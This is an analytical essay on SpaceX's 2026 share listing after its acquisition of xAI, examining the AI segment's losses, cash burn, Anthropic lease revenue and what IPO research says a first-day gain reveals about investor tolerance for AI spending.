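# SpaceX's 2026 share listing as a test of investors' tolerance for AI losses

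## The listing and why it was called a test of AI spending

SpaceX is an American rocket and satellite company that Elon Musk founded in 2002. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 12 June 2026, after investors paid about $75 billion for them in what was then the largest share sale in history. Four months earlier, SpaceX had bought xAI, Musk's artificial-intelligence company, which was spending far more than it earned. Anyone who bought SpaceX shares therefore took on part of xAI's losses, and several journalists and analysts treated the sale as a test of whether stock market investors would pay for AI development on this scale before it became profitable.

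An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares to the public. Banks collect orders, the company sets an offer price, and buyers pay that price before trading starts. SpaceX's offer price was $135. SpaceX committed to a single price for all investors worldwide in its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026), the version for European buyers. Once trading begins, investors sell the shares to one another at whatever price they agree on, and the company gets none of that money. A later fall in the price makes SpaceX's next share sale harder but does not reduce the $75 billion it raised in the IPO.

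### How xAI came to belong to SpaceX

xAI dates from 2023 and makes the chatbot Grok. In March 2025 it bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which Musk also owned, in an all-stock deal that Fortune (2026) put at $33 billion. Private investors went on supplying it with money. Singh (2026), in *Elon Musk merges SpaceX and xAI in USD 1.25 trillion deal*, reported that xAI raised $20 billion in January 2026 at a valuation of $230 billion; $2 billion of that came from Tesla, Musk's car company.

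SpaceX and xAI signed their merger agreement on 31 January 2026 and completed the deal on 2 February. Under SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026), each xAI share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share, and xAI's staff could choose $75.46 in cash instead for many of their shares. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), so xAI's owners received about a fifth of the combined company. The cash price is roughly consistent with xAI's valuation. At $75.46 each, xAI's roughly 3.2 billion outstanding shares were worth about $241 billion, and shares still owed to investors and staff make up the difference. The cash price and exchange ratio also imply a price of about $527 per SpaceX share, or $105 after a five-for-one split in May, and buyers in the June offering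 paid 28% more than the split-adjusted price.

The $250 billion is poor evidence of what outsiders would have paid for xAI. Musk controlled both companies, and on xAI's side a single director recommended the terms to the shareholders. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) contrasts SpaceX, a rocket maker with few credible competitors, with xAI, which had billions of dollars of debt and comparatively little revenue, and whose main sources of income included several of Musk's other businesses. The merger may have been a rescue, and public investors had no chance to accept or reject the combined company until June.

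The merged company reports its results in three segments. The Space segment launches satellites, cargo and astronauts on Falcon rockets and is developing a larger, fully reusable rocket called Starship. The Connectivity segment is mainly Starlink, which sells satellite internet and had about 10.3 million subscribers at the end of March 2026. The AI segment, which SpaceX later renamed "Super Intelligence", includes Grok, X and xAI's data centres, and leases some of the data centres' computing capacity to other companies. SpaceX also plans to put data centres into orbit, starting in 2028 at the earliest, and gives this as its main commercial reason for combining the rocket and AI businesses.

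### Two ways of losing money

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus in which the company disclosed its finances and risks before the sale, reports a 2025 operating loss of $6.4 billion for the AI segment. The other two segments made a combined operating profit of $3.8 billion, leaving an operating loss of about $2.6 billion across all three. An operating loss is the amount by which a business's running costs exceed its revenue. Those costs include depreciation, the yearly charge for the wear of equipment, but not interest or tax. Press reports often gave the company's net loss instead, which is larger because it also includes interest, tax and other items. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), for example, gives a net loss of $4.9 billion.

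Cash burn is the cash a business uses up after paying its running costs and buying long-lived assets such as chips and data centres. It can be several times the operating loss, because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over years, while the company pays for it upfront. SpaceX's operating loss for the first three months of 2026 was $1.9 billion. In that period its cash fell by $8.9 billion, from $24.75 billion to $15.85 billion, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*. The fall in cash is only a rough measure of burn, because new borrowing adds to the balance. People who spoke of investors' tolerance in 2026 mostly had cash burn in mind. They were asking whether investors would keep supplying money, at a price the company would accept, to a business whose AI spending exceeded its income.

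### From the first draft to the fall below $135

SpaceX submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 30 March 2026 and made the filing public on 20 May. It sold about 555.6 million shares in June. The shares closed at $160.95 on 12 June, the first day of trading, 19% above the offer price.

The gain did not last, and in mid-July the shares traded below $135 for the first time. On 27 July the research firm EMARKETER published the article that stated the idea of a test most directly. In early December the shares were slightly below the offer price. By then the AI segment had reported an operating profit, though its investment spending was still rising.

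### Who called it a test, and of what

EMARKETER's *IPOs test investor appetite for unprofitable AI giants* (2026) called SpaceX's debut the "first major test" of whether investors would keep funding AI companies that burn billions while profits remain distant. It described the size of the sale, larger than all US IPOs of the previous two years combined, as a sign both of how much capital AI development needs and of growing doubt about the returns. Analyst Jacob Bourne, quoted in the article, called the merger a "double-edged sword" because xAI gained SpaceX's resources and standing but also became part of a story about SpaceX's lack of profit.

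Bourne's remark comes from *AI's Next Chapter*, an EMARKETER podcast episode of 10 July, where the discussion is much less conclusive than the article. Bourne thought the merger amplified the question of profitability facing the whole AI sector, and that much of SpaceX's valuation rested on the unproven idea of data centres in space. Nate Elliott, another of the firm's analysts, doubted that the listing said much about xAI at all. He compared judging xAI by SpaceX's valuation to studying McDonald's revenues to learn about salads. The host, Marcus Johnson, started to ask whether a poor showing by SpaceX would be a "referendum", but rephrased the question before saying on what. Bourne answered that the two businesses' finances were very different, though xAI would increasingly depend on SpaceX.

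Elliott's comparison of SpaceX's AI business to salads at McDonald's fits the company's revenue better than its spending. The AI segment brought in 17% of SpaceX's revenue in 2025 but took 61% of its capital expenditure, the money that goes into long-lived assets. With most of that money going to AI, investors who bought shares in June could hardly regard it as a minor part of the business.

The listing had been called a test before EMARKETER's article. A commentary from Fudan University cites a Reuters report of 1 April that described SpaceX as a make-or-break test for "mega IPOs". Eight days before the listing, Carvão (2026) wrote in *Making Sense Of The AI IPO Tsunami Heading For Wall Street* that Wall Street was about to find out whether public investors would accept the capital needs of the leading AI companies, and would price those companies on published accounts for the first time.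 On the day of the listing, NPR's John Ruwitch, in Michigan Public's *SpaceX IPO makes history as largest ever* (2026), counted the sale as the first of "three big tests of investor appetite" for AI-related companies, with OpenAI and Anthropic expected to follow. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Shares Close 19% Higher After Historic $75 Billion IPO* (2026) describes a "sigh of relief" that evening that extended beyond Musk's backers, because optimism about AI had driven the entire stock market higher that year and a flop would have been awkward for the whole market.

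These writers had different tests in mind. The make-or-break test for very large IPOs was whether the market could find $75 billion for one company in one week. The New York Times, in a passage Johnson read out on the podcast, called SpaceX's reception a "crucial gauge" of how ordinary people felt about buying into other AI companies far from profit. EMARKETER was asking about investors' patience with losses. The market plainly found the money in June, but that left the question of patience open.

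Private investors had been paying for AI losses for years, but the stock market's patience would matter more if little private money was left. Elliott thought the AI companies were going public because they were burning cash at an "unconscionable rate", and that OpenAI in particular had tapped every private source it could find. The Week's *Who will win the AI IPO race between SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI?*, which draws on the Financial Times, raises the possibility that stock markets would be less taken with the sector's "vast cash burn" than private backers had been.

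### The inference, step by step

None of these writers sets the argument out in full, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. SpaceX loses money because of AI.
2. Investors know this.
3. They buy the shares anyway.
4. Therefore they tolerate AI losses.

The 2025 accounts support the opening premise, since SpaceX would have had an operating profit without the AI segment. The claim about what investors knew is also mostly right. The losses were in the prospectus, and a week before the listing The Information's *SpaceX Forecasted to Burn $350B by 2030* (2026) described the forecasts that Goldman Sachs, one of the banks selling the shares, had prepared for the IPO. But Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports that four days after the listing a shareholder group, SOC Investment Group, complained to the SEC that SpaceX had not mentioned the exodus of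 xAI's co-founders after the merger. Investors did buy the shares, but an investor may know how much a business lost last year without knowing enough to judge whether the losses will end.

The share price can't isolate what investors think of AI spending, because SpaceX sold one kind of share, which covers everything the company owns. Suppose one buyer values the rockets and Starlink at $150 a share and xAI at minus $15, while another values the rockets and Starlink at $60 and xAI at $75. Both will pay $135, although the first buyer is only tolerating AI for the sake of the rest of the business. A fall in the price is just as hard to interpret. When the shares dropped below $135 in July, investors might have been losing patience with AI spending, or they might have changed their minds about Starship.

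So the purchase could have several explanations besides tolerance for AI losses, and each would lead us to expect different evidence elsewhere.

Starlink is the most obvious explanation for the sale. Morningstar's *6 Charts on SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Financials* describes the satellite business as "effectively subsidizing" xAI's spending. Investors may accept losses that a profitable sister business largely covers but refuse to fund the same losses in a standalone company. OpenAI and Anthropic have no satellite business to cover theirs. If Starlink explains the sale, investors should be less willing to buy shares in AI companies that list by themselves with comparable finances.

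Musk's following is another consideration. On the podcast, Johnson relayed the view of Ryan Mac of the New York Times that buyers were betting on Musk's promises about the future rather than the company's present performance. They also accepted very little say in how much of their money would go into AI, since the offering left Musk in control with about 82% of the votes. Other AI companies cannot rely on this kind of faith, because it is in Musk personally. It should show up in who bought the shares and the reasons they gave.

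Scarcity could have produced the same result even without much investor confidence. SpaceX was selling only a little over 4% of itself, based on the $1.675 trillion valuation, before new money, that Morningstar reported. The day before trading began, The Next Web (2026) reported that investors had ordered nearly four times as many shares as were on offer. When so few shares are available, a minority of enthusiasts can set the price while most doubters stay away. Existing shareholders had also signed lock-ups, agreements not to sell until set dates after the IPO. If scarcity held the price up, the price should weaken as those dates pass and more shares reach the market.

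The general market is the hardest of the four to separate from tolerance for AI losses. New shares tend to do well when the whole market is rising, so the usual correction is to subtract the market's movement from the share's own. But if Bloomberg was right that hopes for AI pushed up the whole market in 2026, this also removes some of the enthusiasm that EMARKETER wanted to measure.

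## What the accounts show about AI losses and spending

When investors bought SpaceX shares in June 2026, the latest published accounts showed the AI segment losing about twice as much as the satellite business earned. By the third quarter the segment was making an operating profit, but it was spending more than twice as much on data centres and equipment as in the first quarter. It burned more cash than in the first quarter and needed more money from elsewhere, so operating losses alone are a poor measure of what SpaceX's shareholders were tolerating.

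### Revenue, losses and investment since 2024

The figures up to March 2026 come from SpaceX's prospectus. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the second-quarter results, and EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) drew on the company's third-quarter filing. SpaceX restated its earlier accounts as if xAI and X had always belonged to it, because Musk controlled all the companies. SpaceX's shareholders did not bear the 2024 and 2025 losses when they occurred. The table gives the AI segment's results in billions of dollars. The last column shows the operating profit of Connectivity, the segment that contains Starlink.

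| Period | AI revenue | AI operating result | AI capital expenditure | Connectivity operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.62 | −1.56 | 5.63 | 2.01 |
| 2025 | 3.20 | −6.36 | 12.73 | 4.42 |
| Q1 2026 | 0.82 | −2.47 | 7.72 | 1.19 |
| Q2 2026 | 2.56 | −1.26 | 15.83 | 1.66 |
| Q3 2026 | 7.56 | +0.43 | 16.44 | 2.37 |

The AI segment's third-quarter profit of $431 million is consistent with the company's totals. SpaceX had operating income of $2.79 billion, of which Connectivity earned $2.37 billion, leaving about $420 million for AI and Space combined. Space must therefore have come close to breaking even, after losing $542 million in the second quarter.

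The AI segment's operating loss quadrupled in 2025, rising by $4.8 billion, mostly because research and development costs rose by $3.9 billion. SpaceX attributed $1.7 billion of the extra research cost to depreciation of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run AI models, and $1.4 billion to infrastructure and rented cloud computing. Most of the rest went on staff. Research and development alone cost $5.1 billion, well above the segment's revenue.

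Earlier losses had a different cause. The segment lost $3.97 billion in 2023, but $3.78 billion of that was a write-down, mainly of the Twitter brand after Musk renamed the network X. The loss fell by more than half the following year, but the AI business had nothing to do with that improvement, so 2023 is a misleading baseline for judging its performance.

Connectivity, the satellite business, earned more than the AI business lost in 2024, but less in 2025 and in the first quarter of 2026. These were the most recent results available to buyers in the June offering. In the second quarter Connectivity's profit again exceeded the AI loss, but SpaceX still made a small operating loss of $143 million because its rocket business also lost money.

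Press reports disagree about SpaceX's net loss in the third quarter of 2025, a year before its profitable third quarter. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, gives $5.5 billion, while Wheatley (2026), in *SpaceX's stock soars as Elon Musk reveals crushing earnings and revenue beat*, gives $1.1 billion. The larger figure is very unlikely given the prospectus, which reports a loss of $4.9 billion for the whole of 2025, including $0.5 billion in the first quarter. Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (2026) puts the second-quarter loss at about $1 billion, so a third-quarter loss of $5.5 billion would have required a fourth-quarter profit of about $2 billion. According to the summary of the results call in *Earnings call transcript* (2026), $5.5 billion is the improvement from a loss of $1.1 billion to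 a profit of $4.4 billion, not the loss itself.

Those are net losses for the whole company. The changes that EconoTimes reports imply that the AI segment had an operating loss of about $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Over the following year, the segment's revenue rose by $6.7 billion and its costs by $4.6 billion. That improved its result by about $2.1 billion, to an operating profit of $431 million.

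Wheatley also calls the third-quarter result SpaceX's first-ever profit, but the restated accounts include net income of $791 million for 2024. Net income is a poor guide to the AI business. In the third quarter of 2026, it exceeded operating income by $1.6 billion, so much of it came from outside the company's operations. Non-operating items can move sharply in either direction; in 2024 and 2025 they included unrealised gains and losses on digital assets.

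### From operating loss to cash burn

To get from the operating loss to the cash that the AI segment used, one can start with adjusted EBITDA. This is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and certain other items that the company leaves out, which in SpaceX's case include pay in shares and restructuring charges. The 2025 operating loss of $6.36 billion breaks down as follows:

- $3.57 billion of depreciation and of amortisation, the equivalent charge for intangible assets such as brands
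- $1.06 billion of pay in shares, which uses no cash
- $0.49 billion of restructuring charges, mainly to settle with former Twitter employees
- $1.24 billion of remaining loss, which is the adjusted EBITDA loss

The last item is roughly what the segment's day-to-day business cost in cash. Adding the $12.73 billion of capital expenditure brings the total to about $14 billion, 2.2 times the operating loss. The true figure was probably somewhat higher, because a legal settlement is eventually paid in cash and the segment also had interest to pay.

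The same calculation for the other periods gives these results, again in billions of dollars:

| Period | AI operating result | AI adjusted EBITDA | AI capital expenditure | Approximate cash used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | −1.56 | +0.35 | 5.63 | 5.3 |
| 2025 | −6.36 | −1.24 | 12.73 | 14.0 |
| Q1 2026 | −2.47 | −0.61 | 7.72 | 8.3 |
| Q2 2026 | −1.26 | +1.15 | 15.83 | 14.7 |
| Q3 2026 | +0.43 | about +5 (estimate) | 16.44 | about 11 (estimate) |

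The method is reasonably consistent with the cash-flow statement for the whole company. In 2025, SpaceX's adjusted EBITDA was $6.6 billion and its operations brought in $6.8 billion of cash. In the first quarter of 2026, the two figures were $1.1 billion and $1.0 billion.

The AI segment's third-quarter cash use has to be estimated from adjusted EBITDA for SpaceX as a whole, which was $8.8 billion, according to Wheatley. If depreciation and share pay in the satellite and rocket businesses were about the same as in the first quarter, those businesses account for about $3.6 billion and the AI segment for about $5.2 billion. Subtracting the $5.2 billion from $16.44 billion of capital expenditure gives cash use of about $11 billion. Even if the satellite and rocket businesses had no depreciation or share pay, the AI segment would still have used about $10 billion.

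Between the first and second quarters, the AI segment's operating loss halved but its cash use rose, exceeding in three months the total for all of 2025. The shares fell after those results, which Barchart attributed to the increase in AI spending. In the third quarter, cash use fell from its peak because revenue had tripled, although capital expenditure reached a new high. At the average rate of those two quarters, the AI segment would take about a year and a half to use $75 billion, the amount raised in the IPO.

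Starlink subsidises AI in terms of profit but not cash, because Starlink has to pay for satellites and the rocket business has to pay for Starship. In the first quarter of 2026, Connectivity's adjusted EBITDA exceeded its capital expenditure by about $0.8 billion, while Space fell short by $1.4 billion. Together they had no spare cash for the AI segment, which used $8.3 billion. SpaceX covered the gap from its existing cash and $7.1 billion of new financing. Similarly, in 2025 Connectivity had a surplus of $3.0 billion and Space had a shortfall of $3.2 billion.

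Much of this spending will reduce profit later, through depreciation. The AI segment's capital expenditure was $40 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If the equipment lasts five years, depreciation will add as much as $8 billion a year to costs, or $2 billion a quarter. Some of that charge is already in the third-quarter result, but a company does not start to depreciate a data centre until it is ready for use. A profit of $431 million could therefore disappear even if no customers leave, unless revenue from the new capacity rises as fast as depreciation.

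### What turned the loss into a profit

The AI segment's revenue was $7.56 billion in the third quarter, up from $813 million a year earlier. Advertising, most of it presumably on X, brought in $538 million. The remaining $7.02 billion came from what SpaceX calls solutions and infrastructure, a category that combines leased computing capacity with subscriptions and other AI products. SpaceX attributed the growth mainly to new cloud agreements, the purchase of the coding company Cursor and wider use of Grok.

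By far the largest contribution came from Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude and competes directly with Grok. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Anthropic is the unnamed "Customer B" behind 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. That is about $5.0 billion, or two-thirds of the AI segment's revenue. *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* (The Next Web, 2026) puts the same customer's share of second-quarter company revenue at 19.5%, which is about $1.5 billion. The increase in Anthropic's payments therefore accounts for roughly $3.5 billion of the segment's $5 billion revenue growth between the two quarters.

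ICTbusiness reports that SpaceX also leases capacity to Google and to Reflection AI, an American start-up. Google's payments were still modest in the third quarter. They must have been less than $1.5 billion, because SpaceX disclosed only two customers that each accounted for more than 10% of revenue, and the second appears to be the US government.

Cursor makes a program that helps software developers write code with AI. In April 2026 SpaceX agreed to supply its owner, Anysphere, with computing capacity, and obtained an option to buy the company for $60 billion in SpaceX shares. If SpaceX had ended the option, it would have owed Cursor $10 billion in cash after the IPO, made up of a $1.5 billion termination fee and $8.5 billion in deferred fees for services. SpaceX announced during the second quarter that it would go ahead with the purchase, and its third-quarter results included Cursor's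 sales.

Because SpaceX paid in shares, the purchase barely affects cash burn or capital expenditure, but it did dilute existing shareholders' stakes. At the IPO price, $60 billion comes to about 444 million new shares, four-fifths as many as SpaceX sold to the public in June. The actual number depended on the average share price over the seven trading days before the deal closed. Some of the segment's growth came from the acquired business, so comparisons with earlier quarters overstate how fast the existing business grew.

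Grok's contribution is harder to see. Subtracting advertising and Anthropic's payments from third-quarter revenue leaves about $2 billion for Grok, X subscriptions, data licensing, Cursor, Google and all the smaller leases together. In the first quarter, before the large leases and the Cursor purchase, Grok and X subscriptions brought in $177 million more than a year earlier. That was healthy growth, but tiny beside the quarter's $2.4 billion research budget. The turn to profit came mainly from renting out data centres, so it is little evidence of whether Grok can pay for its own development.

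### How long the leases last

SpaceX signed its first agreements with Anthropic in May 2026, for access to about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs in its Colossus and Colossus II data centres. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower fees in May and June while the capacity came into use. Either side could end the agreements on 90 days' notice after the first three months.

In its IPO filing, Anthropic disclosed that it has committed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion by 2029, as reported by 杨 (2026) in *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光，Anthropic每月付款逾30亿美元，Q3营收占比超1/3*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. From December 2026 the payments amount to about $3.1 billion a month, so the widely reported monthly fee is out of date. The total could be lower because Anthropic can give 90 days' notice on one agreement from January 2027 and on the other from March.

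In *Anthropic and SpaceX*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated that the agreements could end in early April and at the end of May 2027. If Anthropic left on those dates, its payments from December onwards would total less than $19 billion, a small part of the $120.5 billion. SpaceX itself put the contracted sales from all the cloud agreements it signed in the second quarter at $14.1 billion, although Anthropic's original agreements alone would have brought in close to $45 billion over three years. SpaceX presumably counted only the part that customers could not cancel.

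Musk wrote in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short notice period, so it doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic's commitment is weak. According to the prospectus, SpaceX wanted to be able to take capacity back for its own projects. The clause would let SpaceX return the chips to Grok if needed, but the segment would then lose the revenue that made it profitable. When the SEC's staff asked in late May whether SpaceX had considered filing the Anthropic agreements publicly, the company also based its argument for not filing them on the 90-day exit, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

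Without Anthropic's $5.0 billion in the third quarter, and with costs unchanged, SpaceX's AI segment would have lost about $4.6 billion instead of making $431 million. This is close to a worst case, since SpaceX could have leased the chips to someone else or saved some of the electricity. But a customer the size of Anthropic is hard to replace quickly, and the reasons that might lead it to cut back could apply to other AI companies too. Anthropic is not wholly dependent on SpaceX, because it also has agreements with Nscale and Lambda, which rent out AI data centres.

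### One AI company's spending as another's revenue

A sceptic could object that the AI segment's profit has only moved the losses to other companies, because SpaceX records Anthropic's spending on computing as revenue while the industry as a whole is no closer to covering its costs. Craig Moffett, of the research firm MoffettNathanson, argued in an October interview with the technology newsletter Stratechery that the AI investment boom ultimately needs businesses outside the technology sector to pay for AI products, EconoTimes reports. SpaceX's third-quarter filing does not show how far this has happened, because the company does not break down its AI revenue by customers' industries.

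Anthropic's payments to SpaceX can be defended as ordinary trade. A landlord's rent is real income even if the tenant's shop is losing money, and Anthropic receives a service that it needs and could buy from others. The arrangement would be more suspect if SpaceX had given Anthropic the money to pay its bills, as happens when a supplier invests in a customer that then buys from it. The terms that SpaceX disclosed in its prospectus include no such funding.

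I think the reply settles the accounting question, since SpaceX did earn its third-quarter profit, but leaves Moffett's question open. SpaceX's tenants are all in the AI industry, so it is exposed to that industry however good the leases are. If Anthropic pays with money from its own customers, the leases show that people will pay enough for AI to cover part of its cost. If it pays with money from investors, SpaceX's profit depends on the patience of Anthropic's investors as well as its own. The AI segment's results can't show which is the case, so the profit is weaker evidence than it first appears that the AI industry no longer needs tolerant investors.

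The leases change what SpaceX's shareholders are funding. In the 2025 accounts, most of the extra spending went on chips and computing for the segment's own research, with no certain buyer for the result. By the third quarter of 2026, a customer was renting part of that equipment for more than a billion dollars a month. An investor might accept heavy spending on data centres that others will rent, but not the losses of a chatbot that trails its competitors. If investors still support SpaceX's spending in the autumn, that will therefore be only indirect evidence that they support Grok.

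### What management expects

SpaceX has given one clear near-term revenue target. On the August results call, management said it expected annualised revenue of $100 billion by the end of the year (Dolphin Research, *SpaceX (Trans)*, 2026). This figure is December's revenue, including Cursor, multiplied by twelve, not a forecast of full-year 2026 revenue. To meet the target, SpaceX would need about $8.3 billion in revenue in December, compared with a monthly average of $4.9 billion in the third quarter.

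Contracts that SpaceX had already signed cover most of the required increase. Anthropic's payments are due to rise from about $1.7 billion a month in the third quarter to $3.1 billion in December. In August SpaceX disclosed a further $6.7 billion of six-month cloud contracts starting in October, worth an average of $1.1 billion a month. Adding the rise in Anthropic's payments and the new contracts to the third-quarter monthly average gives about $7.4 billion. Growth at Starlink, Cursor and the other leases would have to supply the remaining $0.9 billion, which looks achievable but depends on SpaceX bringing the new capacity into use on time.

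A much higher figure circulated after the October results. 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX CFO guides to $33B to $37B in Q1 2027 revenue* (2026) attributes that range to the finance chief, Bret Johnsen. Its only source is another user's post on X, which Musk reposted on 1 November, twelve days after the results call. The repost suggests that Musk was happy for the number to spread, but it does not establish that Johnsen gave it on the call, so the range remains unconfirmed as guidance.

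The increase would also be very steep. Revenue would have to be a third to a half higher than the $25 billion a quarter implied by the December target rate. Anthropic's higher fee adds about $4.3 billion to the third-quarter total of $14.6 billion. Even if $4 billion of the six-month contracts falls in the first quarter of 2027, the sum is only about $23 billion. SpaceX would need at least another $10 billion from new leases, existing customers or acquisitions.

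The company's capital expenditure was $18.4 billion in the second quarter. In August, Johnsen told investors to expect similar spending in each of the next two quarters (Fortune, 2026), and the company spent $19.6 billion in the third. The October results release contained no full-year forecast, according to Gerut, but another quarter at that level would bring the 2026 total to between $66 billion and $68 billion.

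### What the AI segment's figures leave out

SpaceX does not report xAI's results separately from X's. In 2023 and 2024 nearly all of the segment's revenue came from X, through advertising, subscriptions and data licensing, and the two businesses' costs are also hard to separate. The segment had positive adjusted EBITDA in 2024 because X earned money before depreciation and AI spending was still comparatively low. xAI's own loss in 2025 was larger than $6.36 billion if X kept making money that year, and smaller if X lost money. The rise in research costs shows that AI caused most of the deterioration, but not how much xAI lost.

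SpaceX also reports the data centres it rents to Anthropic in the same segment as those it uses to train Grok, and it publishes no profit figure for either activity. This has become more important since the leases began. The leases might be earning several billion dollars a quarter and covering an equally large loss on Grok, or both activities might be close to breaking even. If Grok is losing that much, SpaceX could reduce its losses by giving up on its own models, and shareholders who stayed would be showing patience with Grok in particular. If both are close to breaking even, shareholders would have much smaller losses to tolerate.

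The boundary between the segments is also somewhat arbitrary. According to the prospectus, SpaceX's planned orbital data centres will be economical at large scale only if Starship is fully reusable. But SpaceX counts Starship's development costs under Space, where research spending rose from $1.8 billion in 2024 to $3.0 billion in 2025. SpaceX would be developing the rocket anyway for Starlink and its Moon and Mars plans, so not all of this should count as AI spending. Still, if its plans for orbital computing are credible, the AI segment's capital expenditure is a low estimate of what the company is investing in AI.

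## What research on earlier listings says an IPO can reveal

Most new shares rise on their first day of trading, and in every year since 2013 most of the companies listing in the United States had been losing money, so it is not very surprising that investors bought shares in SpaceX despite its large AI losses. Finance research on thousands of listings gives a rough idea of how much of SpaceX's reception needs a special explanation.

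### Why new shares usually rise on the first day

Jay Ritter, an emeritus professor at the University of Florida, keeps the standard record of US listings. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, counts 9,343 IPOs from 1980 to 2025, leaving out investment funds, banks, very cheap shares and a few other groups. On average, the shares closed their first day 19.0% above the offer price. The median was only 7.0%, because a few huge jumps pull up the average, and about one share in six closed below its offer price. The average gain was 7.2% in the 1980s, 64.6% in 1999 and 2000, and 29.3% in 2025. Another of Ritter's compilations, *IPOs are, on average, underpriced everywhere* (2026), reports the same pattern in other countries.

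SpaceX's first-day gain was therefore almost exactly average, as the investment adviser HB Wealth pointed out in *Can SpaceX Break the Post Pandemic IPO Curse?* (2026). But most of the companies in that average were much smaller. Ritter's tables of long-run returns, *Initial Public Offerings* (2025), show an average first-day gain of 9.6% for companies with at least $1 billion in annual sales, and 18.5% for loss-making companies with sales above $100 million. A gain between about 10% and 20% would have been ordinary for a company like SpaceX.

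Oddly, companies regularly sell shares for less than buyers will pay a few hours later. In Kevin Rock's 1986 explanation, which Ljungqvist (2004), in *IPO Underpricing*, calls perhaps the best known of its type, some investors can tell good offerings from bad ones and order only the good ones, while everyone else orders both. Suppose an uninformed investor orders $100 of shares in each of two offerings, one of which will rise by 30% and the other fall by 10%. The average first-day return is 10%. But because informed investors also order the good shares, the uninformed investor gets only $25 of those and the full $100 of the bad ones. The investor gains $7.50 on the first and loses $10 on the second, a return of −2% on the $125 invested.

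Uninformed investors who kept losing money this way would stop buying. Rock assumed that companies need them because informed investors cannot afford to buy whole offerings. Companies therefore must price their shares low enough for the uninformed to break even, so the average new share rises on its first day even if nobody is especially enthusiastic about it.

In countries that allot shares by lottery, researchers can test this directly by weighting each first-day return by the chance of receiving any shares. Ljungqvist reports that Koh and Walter found the average return on 66 Singapore offerings fell from 27% to 1% after this adjustment. In Coakley, Instefjord and Shen's (2007) study of 562 Chinese IPOs from 1996 to 2001, the median return fell from 116% to 0.51%. Returns fell less in Britain, where Levis found that the average dropped from 8.6% to about 5% for small and medium-sized orders.

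Rock's account works less well for the United States, where the banks choose who gets shares. If large institutions are the informed investors, they should avoid overpriced offerings. But Hanley and Wilhelm (1995) found that institutions' allocations were about as large in overpriced offerings as in underpriced ones.

Lawrence Benveniste and Paul Spindt's *How Investment Bankers Determine the Offer Price and Allocation of New Issues* (1989) offers an explanation that suits the American system better. Before setting the price, the bank asks investors how many shares they want and what they would pay. An investor who thinks the shares are worth a lot has good reason to hide it, since an honest answer would raise the price. To get honest answers, the bank gives more shares to investors who reveal strong demand and few or none to those who bid low. It also sets the price somewhat below what the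 strong bidders revealed, so that a large allocation is a reward. Regular clients will take some shares in poor offerings to keep their access to later ones, which would explain what Hanley and Wilhelm found.

If Benveniste and Spindt are right, good news during the sale should raise the offer price by only part of the increase in what investors will pay, and the rest should come on the first day of trading. Hanley (1993), in *The underpricing of initial public offerings and the partial adjustment phenomenon*, confirmed this by comparing offer prices with the price ranges companies had published beforehand. In Ritter's figures for 1980 to 2025, shares priced above the range gained 50% on the first day, compared with 12% for those within it and 3% for those below it. The offer price relative to the range is therefore an earlier sign of demand than the first-day gain, and partly predicts that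 gain.

Neither theory rules out enthusiasm among buyers. Ljungqvist doubts that rewards for information can explain all the money companies gave up in some periods, and Oxera (2018) describes a less innocent possibility, that banks give cheap shares to clients who pay them fees for other business. The average first-day gain in 1999, 70%, would be hard to explain without some excitement among buyers, but a gain of 19% can be explained without it.

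### How loss-making companies have fared

In the 1980s, 19% of the companies in Ritter's tables had lost money in the year before listing. The share was 78% in 1999 and 2000, 46% in the following decade and 70% from 2011 to 2025. Part of the increase comes from biotechnology and drug companies, which often list before they have anything to sell. About half of the other companies that listed between 2001 and 2025 were also losing money. By this measure, investors were fairly cautious in the most recent year, when the share was 53%.

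So investors were already willing to buy shares in loss-making companies before 2026, though not necessarily with good results. Ritter drew attention in 1991 to the poor three-year returns of newly listed companies, and the 2025 tables extend the record to companies that listed between 1980 and 2023. The returns below start from the close of the first day, so they exclude the first-day gain. The last column compares each company with an established one of similar market value and ratio of accounting value to market value.

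| Company at IPO (sales in 2024 dollars) | Number | Three-year return | Compared with the market | Compared with similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-making, sales under $100 million | 2,863 | −10.2% | −40.5 points | −29.7 points |
| Profitable, sales under $100 million | 2,305 | +25.7% | −25.3 points | −2.6 points |
| Loss-making, sales over $100 million | 1,011 | +26.6% | −2.3 points | −5.8 points |
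| Profitable, sales over $100 million | 3,002 | +40.3% | −3.0 points | +5.6 points |

HB Wealth concluded from past listings that SpaceX's lack of profits would probably weigh on its shares, and that profitability mattered more than size. Ritter's numbers only partly support this. Loss-making companies trailed the market by 30.5 points, but small companies accounted for most of that gap. Among companies with sales over $100 million, those with losses did no worse against the market than those with profits. They did do worse against similar companies, by about 11 points, a much smaller disadvantage than small loss-making companies had.

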